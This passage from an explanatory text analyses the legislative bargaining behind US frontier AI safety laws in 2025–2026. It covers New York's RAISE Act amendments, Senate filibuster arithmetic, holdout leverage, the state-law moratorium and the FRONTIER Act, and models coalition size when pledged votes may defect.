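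The governor used a New York custom called the *chapter amendment*. She tells the sponsors and the legislative leaders which changes she wants. If they agree, she signs the bill as it stands, and the legislature later passes a second bill that amends the new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that such changes range from technical corrections to serious dilution. Chapter amendments let New York's governor propose her own text after the legislature has finished voting, rather than only sign or veto the legislature's. California has no such routine, so anyone there who wants to satisfy the governor has to do so before the final vote or in another bill the following year.

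Hochul first proposed a text that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as nearly identical to California's SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the act if the sponsors refused. Neither side moved for a time, because Hochul treated her text as a final offer and the legislators thought it gave away too much. They reached a deal in December, and on the 19th she signed the original act on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it.

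The sponsors recovered several provisions that California's text lacked. Large developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the duty to report begins as soon as they reasonably believe one has occurred. They must describe their safety measures in detail and explain how they handle risks, whereas under Hochul's draft they would have explained how they "approach" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. According to MultiState, the department can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements, and developers will fund the office through an assessment that was in neither the original bill nor California's law.

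The act as passed applied to models trained with computing power above a set threshold and at a cost of more than $100 million. The final version reserves its main duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Route Fifty points out that many AI companies raise huge sums while earning little, and that the cost test would also have covered Chinese developers with lower revenues. MultiState is less concerned and judges that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Under the final law, a low-revenue developer of a frontier model must still publish a report before releasing the model but doesn't have to publish and follow a full safety framework. The change is most likely to benefit companies that can afford to train a frontier model but don't yet have many customers.

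The law also no longer bars a developer from releasing a model it judges to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Instead, the developer must assess the risk and disclose its assessment. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The definition no longer covers models trained to imitate larger ones, as the legislature's version did.

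Some of the changes are arguably improvements. The threshold for the gravest harms fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent danger to life. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which may help the state defend it in court against claims that it burdens interstate commerce. Similar definitions in New York and California also let developers prepare much of the same paperwork for both states. A legislator could value that consistency too, if the alternative was a stricter law that companies spent years fighting.

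According to MultiState, the legislature had already dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections before sending Hochul the bill, so those two omissions from the final act were not concessions to her. Bores said existing labour law covered most of what the whistleblower section was meant to do.

The large margin achieved little, partly because of timing. The governor had until the end of the year to act, and by December the legislators had long since finished their regular session. To override a veto, they would have had to return or take the fight into a new session, when they needed her cooperation on the budget and their own bills. As in California, legislators who had voted for the bill in June had not committed to overriding a veto.

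Suppose the original act was worth 10 to the sponsors, Hochul's first proposal 5 and no law 0. Rejecting her proposal and forcing a veto would make sense only if they thought an override had a better than even chance. If the improved deal was worth 6, that chance would have had to be above 60 per cent. Votes beyond the two-thirds threshold mattered only insofar as they made an override more likely, and a supporter of the bill who would not vote to override did not.

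A veto would also have hurt Hochul. She would have had to explain why New York had no such law when California did, and after signing the act she said the state was setting the national standard. That probably explains why she later changed her final offer. The size of the legislative majority may have contributed by making a veto look worse to the public. If so, the surplus votes had some value even without the prospect of an override.

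Both sides could claim success. Gounardes said the legislature had passed the strongest law in the country despite technology investors' attempt to write their own, and Bores said the deal proved that California's SB 53 was not the upper limit some in the industry had thought it was. Both statements could be true even if the two men had lost a lot, because they compare the final act with California's law, not with the bill the two had persuaded the legislature to pass.

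The second bill, which amended the act, also needed votes, but only ordinary majorities. Once Hochul had signed the first bill, legislators could in principle have broken their side of the bargain and kept the stronger act. But the governor would then have been far less willing to sign anything on a promise the next year. The amending bill was ready the day before the 2026 session began.

### Sixty votes in the Senate

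In the US Senate, ending debate on a bill is often harder than passing it. A *filibuster* is an attempt to block a measure by refusing to let debate end. Ending debate, called *cloture*, takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes. Senators once had to keep talking to sustain a filibuster, but *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains that an objection is now enough. As a result, 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support.

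In September 2026, a bill on the electricity costs of data centres showed how little a majority can count for, although it wasn't a frontier AI bill. It would have directed states to consider standards under which technology companies, not households, pay for the grid upgrades that data centres require. The House passed it 417–3, far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Republican senators first tried to pass the bill by *unanimous consent*, which works only if nobody objects. One Democrat objected that the bill didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). On 30 September, a cloture vote on whether to take the bill up failed 57–43. Those 57 votes would have passed the bill with six to spare if it had reached a final vote. Four came from Democrats Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock,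 according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

John Thune, then the Republican majority leader, said Democrats wanted to deny his party a success before the elections. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill toothless and said his party wanted to make companies pay by law. Both explanations fit the vote, and both may be true. The House majority had been so large partly because the bill required so little. A state could consider the standards and then reject them, and Schumer objected to precisely that. Making the standards binding might have won the three missing votes and many more, but it might also have driven away Republicans who had agreed only to a voluntary scheme.

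Some bills avoid the 60-vote stage through *budget reconciliation*, which lets the Senate pass measures on spending and taxes with a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, a senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A tax on developers or money for a federal testing centre might survive. A duty to report safety incidents probably would not, because its purpose is to inform the government and any effect on the budget is small. The sponsors of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws faced the same difficulty and tied it to federal broadband funds.

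### The numbers for January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will hold 56 Senate seats now that the last race has been called (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). By 2 December they had won at least 259 House seats, with three still undecided (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The next table shows how many Republicans a Democratic bill would need if every Democrat voted for it.

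| Route | House votes | Republicans needed | Senate votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill, President Trump signs | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Reconciliation bill, President Trump signs | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Override of a veto | 290 | 31 | 67 | 11 |

If Democrats win the three remaining House races, the 31 becomes 28. The assumption that all Democrats vote together matters more. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, quotes the political scientist Gregory Wawro's warning that the larger majority will not necessarily vote together, and several of the new senators come from states that usually elect Republicans. Every Democratic senator who opposes an ordinary bill adds one to the number of Republicans it needs, so three defections would raise that number to seven.

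Democrats could instead change the Senate's rules by setting a new precedent, which takes a simple majority. They would need 51 votes because Vice President Vance would break a tie against them, so the change could survive five defections. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), a commentary by the reform group Expand Democracy, counts at least four members of the caucus who have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster, and two more would be enough to block the change.

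A smaller reform might suit AI bills better. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed keeping the 60-vote rule but letting bipartisan bills pass by a simple majority. A few early Republican partners could then help by more than their own votes, because their support would also reduce the number of votes the bill needs. The proposal itself needs 67 votes, and its sponsors hope to hold the vote before Daines retires in January.

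Abolishing the filibuster or gaining four Republican senators would get a frontier AI bill with 56 Democratic votes to President Trump's desk, but he could veto it until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators (those four and seven more) and the 31 House Republicans, all voting against a president of their own party.

The same arithmetic helps Democrats block bills they oppose. Suppose Republicans propose a federal law that preempts state AI rules, and Trump is ready to sign it. With 44 senators, Republicans would need 16 Democrats to end debate in the Senate and at least 42 Democrats to pass the bill in the House. Democrats could lose 15 senators and still sustain a filibuster, though they would need Republican votes to pass an AI law themselves.

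## What a pivotal holdout can demand

A *holdout* is a pivotal or possibly pivotal official who withholds support to obtain changes. Carla was a holdout in the committee of five. Ana and Ben already backed the bill, and she offered the third vote in return for lower penalties. What she can get depends on how much the others value the bill, whether someone else could take her place, how soon the session ends, and whether anyone believes she would vote no.

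### Carla's price

Suppose the bill is worth 10 to Ana and Ben, and passing no bill is worth 0. Carla will vote yes only if they accept changes that lower the bill's value to them by at least 1. If nobody else can supply the third vote, they should accept any changes that lower it by less than 10, so their concession will fall between 1 and 10. If the bill were worth only 3 to them, Carla could never get a concession larger than 3. Sponsors who badly want a law can therefore expect to concede more.

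A pivotal holdout can demand less when someone else could supply the needed vote. If Dev would vote yes in exchange for changes that reduce the bill's value to Ana and Ben by 4, Carla cannot get changes that reduce it by more than 4, because Ana and Ben would turn to Dev instead.

A deadline favours whichever side minds less if no law passes. On the last night of a session, Ana and Ben may have no time to negotiate with Dev, which puts Carla's ceiling back at 10. But Carla also loses her changes if time runs out.

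Carla's threat is credible only if she would prefer no law to the current bill. Otherwise Ana and Ben can call the vote and she will vote for the bill. But they can't observe her preferences, and a legislator who bargains with the same people every year may vote down a bill she likes so that they take her next threat seriously. Carla can also promise her constituents that she will vote no unless the penalties are reduced, which strengthens her threat but makes it harder for her to accept a compromise.

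### The Shapley–Shubik index

In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power that reflects how many substitutes a member has. If members join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from losing to winning. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member does so. With *n* members there are *n*! orders, meaning *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1.

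Suppose Ana and Ben vote as a bloc, while Dev and Ellen will never vote yes. A majority then needs both the bloc and Carla. They can join in either order, and whichever joins second completes the majority, so each has an index of 1/2.

Now suppose Dev becomes persuadable. Three players make six orders.

| Order of joining | Votes after each step | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, Carla, Dev | 2, 3, 4 | Carla |
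| Ana and Ben, Dev, Carla | 2, 3, 4 | Dev |
| Carla, Ana and Ben, Dev | 1, 3, 4 | Ana and Ben |
| Dev, Ana and Ben, Carla | 1, 3, 4 | Ana and Ben |
| Carla, Dev, Ana and Ben | 1, 2, 4 | Ana and Ben |
| Dev, Carla, Ana and Ben | 1, 2, 4 | Ana and Ben |

Carla is pivotal in one of the six orders, so a single possible replacement has cut her index from 1/2 to 1/6. If the players shared a prize of 60 in proportion to their indices, she would get 10 instead of 30. Carla and Dev now have 1/3 together, which is less than Carla had alone. If they bargained as a bloc, the bill would need both blocs, and Carla and Dev would each rise to 1/4. Holdouts can therefore gain by organising, for example through a party caucus.

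The index poorly predicts what a particular holdout will get. If Ana and Ben can play Carla and Dev off against each other, the two holdouts will keep lowering their demands until one reaches the least he or she would accept. The final concession may then be smaller than the index suggests.

The index also treats every order as equally likely, whatever the members think of one another. If Ellen becomes persuadable too, Carla's index stays at 1/6, because Carla, Dev and Ellen could now pass a bill without Ana and Ben. The calculation gives that trio full weight even if they disagree about everything.

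### Spare votes that help and spare votes that don't

Suppose a bill needs three votes to pass, and Ana, Ben and Carla have agreed on a version with a maximum fine of $10 million. On the day of the vote, Carla asks to lower the maximum to $5 million. If the campaign has only these three votes, it must accept her demand, persuade her to ask for less, or lose the bill. If Dev has already promised to vote for the $10 million version, the campaign can refuse her and still win.

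Suppose Dev would vote yes only if the fine fell to $2 million. He could still provide the third vote, but Ana and Ben would rather accept Carla's $5 million fine than his. Carla can therefore ask for more concessions until her terms are as bad for them as Dev's. A spare vote weakens a holdout only if it comes from someone who demands less than the holdout does.

A campaign can overestimate its strength if it counts possible supporters without asking about their terms. A single legislator who likes the bill as it stands protects the campaign much better against a holdout who wants a moderate change than ten legislators who would each gut the bill.

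### Senator Blackburn and the moratorium

In 2025 opponents of state AI laws also faced holdouts. The House had put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into the budget bill, which Republicans were passing by reconciliation to avoid a filibuster. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to satisfy the Byrd rule. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that his version required states to observe the moratorium if they wanted additional money from a federal broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version.

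Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that later wording put the programme's whole $42 billion at risk (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). By late June the moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and research groups such as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

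None of them had a vote in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. But Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four Republican senators had opposed the provision from the start of the debate. Together with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they would have the 51 votes needed to strike it. On these public positions, each of the four was pivotal, because if one changed sides the vote would be 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

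One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had long worked on children's safety online and on protecting performers from imitation. She objected that the moratorium would block state laws on both. Cruz offered to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, and Blackburn accepted. The moratorium remained linked to broadband money. Cruz later told the Senate that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement".

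Blackburn demanded a lot for a senator with three possible substitutes. Perhaps the other three wanted the whole provision removed, so Cruz could not have used them to replace her. He may also have feared that more Republicans would defect, or thought five years of preemption was still a good result. The industry also had reasons to accept the shorter pause. After the revision, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, praised Congress's progress and offered to keep working with it.

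The deal did not satisfy the people Blackburn was trying to protect. Cantwell said the new text did nothing for children or consumers and would shield technology companies from lawsuits and state rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that a ban on state laws that burden the use of AI could lead to a flood of lawsuits. Courts might then produce their own patchwork of rulings.

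Blackburn withdrew less than 24 hours after making the deal. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces her statement, in which she thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before it stopped the states from acting. Cruz blamed outside interests for the collapse.

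Both explanations suggest that Cruz negotiated with the right senator, Blackburn, but on terms her allies would not accept. She may also have changed her mind after studying the text. Either way, Cruz made a large concession and still didn't have her vote. A campaign bargaining with a holdout needs to know whose approval she needs, because she may soon withdraw from a deal that satisfies only her.

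### Why the vote was 99–1

Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour voting session, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

The near-unanimous vote to strike the moratorium overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Even Cruz, who had written the Senate's version, voted to strike it and urged his colleagues to do the same. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the amendment was likely to pass whatever he did. Voting to keep the moratorium would have put senators on record for an unpopular provision without saving it, and many were also impatient to finish the budget bill.

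Public positions before the vote suggest an opposing coalition of about 51 senators. The other 48 voted to strike the pause because it was already going to fail, so nobody had to offer them concessions such as an exemption or a shorter pause. Riker's size principle concerns members who take a share of the winnings, and most of these 48 senators took none.

If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the same senators might have split almost evenly, and the moratorium might have survived in its five-year form. Her decision could have changed nearly 50 recorded votes even if few of her colleagues changed their opinions.

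The later actions of preemption's supporters are better evidence of their views. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of those laws. Those efforts would make little sense if 99 senators had rejected the idea on principle.

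The lopsided vote may still have discouraged an immediate revival of the moratorium. The House could have insisted on restoring it, but Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and other Republicans said they would not support the final bill if it contained the AI language. The bill passed the House 218–214 without it. If two Republicans had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the whole budget bill would have failed, so even a small group of objectors would have been pivotal.

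### The case for one national rule

The moratorium would have suspended state laws without putting federal duties in their place, which made it easy to oppose. The case for a federal law that replaces state rules with national ones is stronger.

A developer releases the same model everywhere, so it may have to meet several reporting deadlines and prepare several versions of the same document. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, presents a national law as a way to replace this patchwork of rules and lighten the compliance burden. It also finds that state bills and foreign rules have converged on a few common measures, such as published safety frameworks. This convergence makes a national standard easier to write, but it also means that the rules so far vary less than "patchwork" suggests.

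In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes a different argument, about competence. He points out that Illinois's law requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to set detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for audits. Bullock also notes that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a vague safety framework, as he thinks xAI has done, and federal rules could require more.

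Developers themselves should also care about a case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Whether or not the danger justified this, Bullock objects that the government relied on powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. A statute could define when officials may intervene and let the affected company appeal.

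Critics reply that preemption makes the federal standard a maximum instead of a minimum. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that states have protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. If the federal standard proves weak, a state that wants a stronger one must first persuade Congress. The two positions are partly compatible, since someone can want federal auditors and still object to losing a state law that no federal rule replaces.

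### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Ending Senate debate on an ordinary bill required 60 votes, so the 53 Republicans there would need at least seven Democrats.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, eventually agreed. On 4 June 2026 the two, joined by two more members from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's central exchange. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks explaining how they handled catastrophic risk, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

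In Bullock's account, both sponsors made concessions, with Obernolte accepting substantial federal duties and Trahan accepting broad preemption. The long search for a Democrat suggests that Trahan had few substitutes and so could ask for a lot. But she had no vote in the Senate and could not deliver the seven Democratic votes needed there. At most, her support might make it easier for some Democratic senators to vote yes.

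Trahan's own side objected at once. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. Massachusetts advocacy groups wrote to her separately. She replied that states would keep their authority over how people and businesses use AI, including over discrimination, deception and consumer harm.

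The dispute was partly about what the preemption clause meant. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also says the draft would preempt a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Bullock thought a court might read the clause even more broadly. He argued that most AI safety advocates and many child safety groups would support the draft or become neutral if it displaced only the kinds of state rules it replaced.

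### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors acted on much of this criticism. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, built from the draft's provisions on frontier models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas the bill covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases.

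Some other changes look more like fixes to the bill than concessions to a holdout. The June draft defined a large developer by annual revenue of over $500 million, as New York's final act does. The July bill lowers the revenue threshold to $50 million and adds a threshold of $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over three years. That would cover more companies that spend heavily before they earn much, while leaving small firms out.

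The July bill also offers safety advocates an emergency provision under which the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Final orders expire after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and developers can challenge them in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which protects developers from improvised emergency restrictions.

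The narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, attributes the group's change of position to the rewritten clause. Several safety groups also praised the new bill, though many still wanted amendments. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere but thought passing it would be hard.

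In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the market of private auditors meant to replace them could take years to build. ARI also objected that the preemption no longer had an end date.

An end date affects who will be the holdout next time. If preemption expires after three years, its supporters must find the votes to renew it, and anyone whose vote they need can make demands. If it is permanent, those who want to restore state powers must find the votes and a president willing to sign. The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July but made it much harder to undo.

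The bill gained no new sponsors as the campaign coalition grew. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six House members who had released the June draft. Winning over Public Knowledge may have reassured Democrats who worried about consumer protection. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, later pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But in September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support.

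### Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

The Senate negotiators had more direct influence over the votes. John Thune, the majority leader, controlled the floor schedule, Cruz chaired the committee, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was the Democrat working with them. Thune and Klobuchar had already gotten a related bill through committee in the previous Congress.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides and others. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

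| | June draft | July bill | September Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Rules specifically on developing AI models | New duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting | State AI laws, exact scope unpublished |
| How long | Three years | No end date | Unpublished |
| Federal power over a model | Mainly audits and penalties | Temporary emergency orders | Power to block some releases |

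Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test their models. Her vote was one of the seven the Republicans needed from Democrats, but she would have helped them more by bringing others. Cantwell, who was not in the talks, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. The Republicans could outvote her in committee, but if several Democrats followed her on the floor, Klobuchar's agreement would not be enough.

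The other holdout was Trump, who called the alarm about AI a hoax and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. A bill strict enough for seven Democrats might be too strict for him. If so, the negotiators couldn't win over both sides by conceding more to one of them.

That depended on whether Trump's opposition was firm. Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that Thune thought the president was "not really dug in". Thune knew him well, but he was also trying to keep the negotiations alive, which gave him a reason to sound hopeful. He had said that guardrails for frontier models made sense, while asking for a light touch.

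*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on a text (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

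The approaching election made it easier for Democrats to refuse. Axios had predicted in June that if they won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's compromise and concede less on preemption. A party that expects a better offer in January can credibly reject one in September. But Democrats who feared a catastrophe before then still had a reason to settle, and the unresolved dispute over testing may be enough on its own to explain the delay.

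### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 House seats by Skinner's count. From January a Democratic bill can pass the House without Republican votes, so its sponsors will not need to concede preemption there. They could instead make the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, which would meet Carson's objection to the June draft.

For Obernolte and many developers, that would remove much of a federal law's value, because companies would still have to follow California's or New York's rules wherever they were stricter.

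With the 56 Senate seats that Altimari and Lesniewski report, Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill, whereas Republicans had needed seven Democrats. Any four of the 44 Republicans could supply those votes, so each has many possible substitutes. If they bargain separately, the Democrats can look for the four who want the least. If Thune can keep them together, they can insist on preemption as a group, just as Carla and Dev did better as a bloc.

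Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will have to start again. Republicans who want national rules therefore have a reason to offer Democrats better terms in December than they did in September. Democrats would have to weigh those terms against what they could get next year, when they will control both chambers but Trump can still veto bills.

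## Extra votes as insurance against defection

A coalition with exactly enough votes wins only if every member votes as promised. *Defection* is when a promised supporter instead votes no, abstains or later changes sides. Riker's size principle allows for this risk, because he expected participants in real politics to form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*). How far above the threshold an unsure leader should aim depends on how reliable the promises are and whether members would defect for the same reason.

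### Forty-one votes from fifty pledges

A bill needs 41 votes to pass California's Assembly. Suppose a campaign judges each pledge to be 90 per cent reliable, and assume that members defect independently of one another. With *n* pledges, the chance of getting exactly *k* votes is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*. The chance that the bill passes is the sum of these chances for every *k* from 41 to *n*.

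| Pledges | Defections the bill can survive | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 43 | 2 | 18% |
| 45 | 4 | 53% |
| 47 | 6 | 81% |
| 50 | 9 | 97.5% |
| 51 | 10 | 98.9% |

A campaign with only 41 pledges has almost no chance of winning, because all 41 members must keep their word. With 45 such pledges, its chance is only slightly better than even, because it should expect four or five defections.

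The value of another pledge depends on how many the campaign already has. The 45th raises the chance of passing from 35 to 53 per cent, while the 51st adds little more than one percentage point. If the law is worth 100 to its sponsors, failure is worth nothing, and no other pledge is available for a smaller concession, they should be willing to give up as much as 34 of that 100 for the 45th pledge but only 1.4 for the 51st.

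Firming up existing pledges may be easier than finding new ones. If the campaign raised the reliability of its 45 pledges from 90 to 95 per cent, the bill's chance of passing would rise to 93 per cent, about what three or four extra pledges would achieve.

Uncertainty doesn't always make a larger coalition worthwhile, because someone has to give something up to get the spare votes. In the committee of five, suppose Ana proposes a division of 100 on the last day of the session, when a failed vote would leave everyone with nothing. She needs two more votes. Each colleague she includes must get 20 and will then vote yes with probability *p*. If she includes two colleagues, she keeps 60 when both agree, so her expected share is 60*p*². If she includes three, she keeps 40 when at least two agree, so her expected share is 40(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

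The two amounts are equal when *p* is 0.75. If her colleagues are more reliable than that, she does better with a minimal coalition, even though her proposal will sometimes fail. If they are less reliable, she does better giving up the 20 to add a third partner.

### Defections with a common cause

Legislators often break their pledges for the same reason, such as a governor or party leader turning against the bill. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of this happening, and each pledge is 45 per cent reliable if it does and 95 per cent reliable if it doesn't. The average reliability is still 90 per cent, but the results change.

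| Pledges | Chance if members defect independently | Chance if a leader may turn against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 45 | 53% | 83% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 90% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

With 50 pledges, the bill now fails about one time in ten instead of one time in forty. Ten more pledges hardly help, because if the leader opposes the bill, 60 pledges will produce only about 27 votes. (The smaller coalitions do better than before, since most of the defections now come in the one case in ten when the bill is doomed anyway.)

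Blocs cause the same problem. If the 50 pledges come from five caucuses of ten members, and each caucus has a 10 per cent chance of leaving as a group, losing one caucus leaves the bill one vote short. The chance that the bill keeps enough votes is then 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent when the same 50 people decide separately.

A campaign facing this kind of risk gains more from supporters who would leave for different reasons. A few Republicans, for example, may stay with a bill after a Democratic governor turns against it. The campaign could also spend its effort on keeping the governor's support, since that is the loss it most needs to prevent.

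### Abstention

A supporter can also defect by abstaining. In a chamber where a bill needs more yes votes than no votes, a supporter who abstains reduces its lead by one, and one who switches to no reduces it by two. Where a bill needs a majority of all members, as in California, abstaining hurts it as much as voting no, because either removes one yes vote. A bill that would have passed 41–20 fails at 40–20 if one supporter abstains.

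Legislators can therefore kill a bill by abstaining, without casting recorded votes against it. They can give advocates an innocent explanation, and advocates may not be able to tell whether it is true, since illness and reluctance look the same on a roll call, as with the 15 Assembly members who did not vote on SB 1047. Abstention is also easier for opponents to request, because a legislator who has promised to support a bill may agree to miss the vote but refuse to vote no.

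A California campaign should therefore ask its supporters to attend and vote yes, and should count undecided members as no votes.

### Trading votes on several projects

Members may also defect because they already have what they wanted. Logrolling is the exchange of political support, especially in a legislature. According to Miller's *Logrolling* (1999), the term probably began on the early American frontier. It once sounded disreputable, though some theorists now argue that the practice can satisfy people's interests efficiently and fairly.

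Suppose each member of the committee of five wants a local project that is worth 10 to that member and costs all five members 1 each. Ana, Ben and Carla agree to vote for one another's projects, so each expects a net gain of 7. The committee votes on Ana's first. Once it has passed, she can save 1 by voting against Ben's project and another 1 by voting against Carla's, since neither can pass without her vote. Ben and Carla can foresee this, so they have little reason to support Ana's project.

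If Dev joins with a project of his own, each member's gain falls to 6. But Ana can no longer defeat Ben's project, because it still passes with the votes of Ben, Carla and Dev. She would save nothing by defecting and might lose their cooperation later. Each of the original three gives up 1 in exchange for a coalition that no single member gains by betraying. Two members defecting together could still defeat a project.

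Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, built a model of vote trading in which the chamber also chooses its voting rule. They found that coalitions would be "minimally necessary", or just large enough to sustain cooperation. Depending on the rule and other conditions, that size could be a bare majority, the whole chamber or anything between. If the committee of five needed four votes to pass a project, any one of the four partners could again defeat the others' projects, so they would need Ellen too.

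In 1979, the political scientist Barry Weingast gave a different reason for large coalitions. Before a coalition forms, members don't know whether they will be in it. If every group of three among the five members is equally likely to win, each member has three chances in five of gaining 7 and two in five of losing 3 by paying for other people's projects. The average gain is 3. If the committee passes all five projects, each member gains 5. Members may therefore adopt a norm of including everybody, known as *universalism*.

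In Weingast's theory, members include everyone because they fear being left out next time. In Carrubba and Volden's, members fear that a partner will renege, so they add only as many people as it takes to make reneging unprofitable. In their model, the chamber almost never chooses a rule that guarantees universal coalitions or one that guarantees bare majorities.

A legislator may support a frontier AI bill in return for help with, say, a housing bill, even though the AI bill isn't a set of local projects. If the housing bill passes first, the AI bill's sponsor can no longer withhold her help if he defects. She could ask for the AI vote to be held first or recruit an extra supporter in case he defects. Where the rules allow it, she could also combine the two measures in one bill so that he can't pass his without hers, although a later legislature could still repeal one and keep the other.

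### Evidence from cabinets

Most of the statistical evidence comes from cabinets, whose parties pass many laws together over several years and so face the problem that Carrubba and Volden described. Volden and Carrubba tested five rival theories with data from 1955 to 1998 and found these results.

| Proposed reason for an oversized government | Result |
|---|---|
| Coalition bargains are harder to maintain | Supported |
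| The largest party is smaller and more extreme | Mixed support |
| The existing policy is more extreme | Not supported |
| The government wants a majority in the upper house | Not supported |
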